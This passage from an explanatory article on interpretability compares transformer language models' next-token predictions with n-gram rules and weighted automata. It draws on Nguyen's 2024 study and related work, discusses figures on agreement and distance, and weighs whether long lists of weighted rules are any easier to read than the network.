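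Scaling up is harder. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) still lists learning probabilistic languages through queries as an open question. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal translation of the transformers behind chatbots into weighted automata, a class that includes probabilistic automata. However, its test of whether two models are identical requires a number of samples that grows with the number of possible texts up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token texts.

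### N-gram rules for transformers

Friedman and colleagues derived their attention rules from GPT-2's weights. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) instead derived rules from a model's training text and measured how well the rules described the model's predictions.

Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. The probability of a next token t is then

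(number of times the pattern occurs in the training data followed by t) / (number of times it occurs followed by any token).

One rule matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". When a story contained "Roxy loved to", this rule and the model both predicted "play", but the next word was "climb".

There are several hundred rules for keeping, dropping and replacing seven tokens. For each position in a text, Nguyen calculated the distribution that each rule gives and selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. The main experiment used a model with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. A second experiment used a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia. None of the test texts were in the models' training data.

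The best rule had the same top prediction as the model in 79 percent of cases on TinyStories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. Those figures come from selecting rules by the largest single gap. Selecting them by total variation distance gives slightly lower agreement:

| Measure | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule: same top prediction | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Best rule: average distance from the model | 0.274 | 0.388 |
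| One rule fixed in advance: same top prediction | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| One rule fixed in advance: average distance from the model | 0.466 | 0.600 |

Agreement on the top prediction is itself a threshold measure. By this measure, a rule that gives "play" 90 percent agrees completely with a model that gives it 20 percent, as long as "play" is the model's top prediction. Nguyen points out that a useless set of rules, one for each token in the vocabulary and each predicting its own token with certainty, could reach 100 percent agreement, because the best of these rules would always match the model's top prediction. But if the model gave two tokens equal probability, the distance between the best rule's prediction and the model's would be at least 0.5.

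The distances show that the n-gram rules are better than that. As the permitted context grew from one token to seven, the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.738 to 0.274. Even with seven tokens, though, the best of several hundred rules puts more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens, on average.

Selecting the rule requires the model's prediction, so the method describes predictions after the fact and can't replace the model. Nguyen likewise calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they don't determine which rule will fit next time. The last two rows of the table show the results when rules are chosen without using the model's prediction. The fixed rule always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

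Judging by another of Nguyen's results, hindsight alone adds roughly 9 points of agreement on TinyStories. Selecting the best ordinary n-gram after the fact, without dropped tokens or wildcards, gave 65.6 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the fixed rule, which chooses from the same n-grams. Allowing dropped tokens and wildcards adds another 12 points, but it also provides more rules to select from, so part of that gain may come from hindsight too.

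Nguyen also trained the same model five times on the same data in different orders. Predictions that varied little between runs tended to be close to some rule, even when the exact context was rare in the training data. During training, the model's predictions first got closer to rules with short contexts and later moved away from them, but kept getting closer to rules with contexts of six or seven tokens.

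Model size hardly mattered within the range tested. On TinyStories, the average distance was 0.275 for the model with 160 million weights and 0.274 for the one with 1.4 billion. These results give little reason to expect the same of today's leading models, which are far larger and do things that short sequences of tokens can't account for. Nguyen gives the example of writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

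Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, got closer to a transformer's probabilities without choosing rules in hindsight. They had transformers continue sample texts from artificial languages with at most 18 symbols, and compared the predictions with those of n-gram models that used counts from the prompt, not the training data. A 3-gram model's probabilities were at an average distance of 0.21 from those of a large transformer. A small neural network that learned how to combine the counts for one, two and three symbols reduced this to 0.16. The correct probabilities for the language were at a distance of 0.36, so the transformer behaved more like an n-gram model than like the process that generated the texts.

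The figure of 0.16 isn't directly comparable with Nguyen's 0.274, because predicting one of 18 symbols is much easier than predicting a word. But it suggests that much of the missing accuracy depends on how n-grams are combined, which no single n-gram rule can express. Akyürek and colleagues had to use a neural network to combine them, though, and that network would need explaining too.

### Whether weighted rules are easier to read

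One objection to all these methods is that a long list of weighted rules is no easier to read than the network, and the sizes support it. The automaton with 5,000 states has about 300,000 probabilities, one for each of its language's 60 symbols in each state. A soft tree with eight levels of branching has about 200,000 weights for images of 784 pixels. Nguyen's rules look short, but using them requires counts from 480 million tokens of stories, which is three times the number of weights in the model.

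Odense argues that one can usually translate a network into logic as precisely as one likes, but that the result may be no easier to interpret than the network. Even rules that reproduced the network's probabilities perfectly would mix real patterns with quirks of the training data. Frosst and Hinton observe that networks rely on a very large number of weak regularities, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the true ones from the quirks.

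The objection is much weaker when a reader has a particular question. To find out why a model predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", a reader needs one rule and the training sentences that match it, which the model's weights don't provide. Frosst and Hinton looked at only the first split in a tree for Connect Four and learned that it separates games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. Someone who wants to know whether home ownership matters to a lender can look up one row in a table of confidences, however long the table is, unless the extraction method dropped that row for being too weak.
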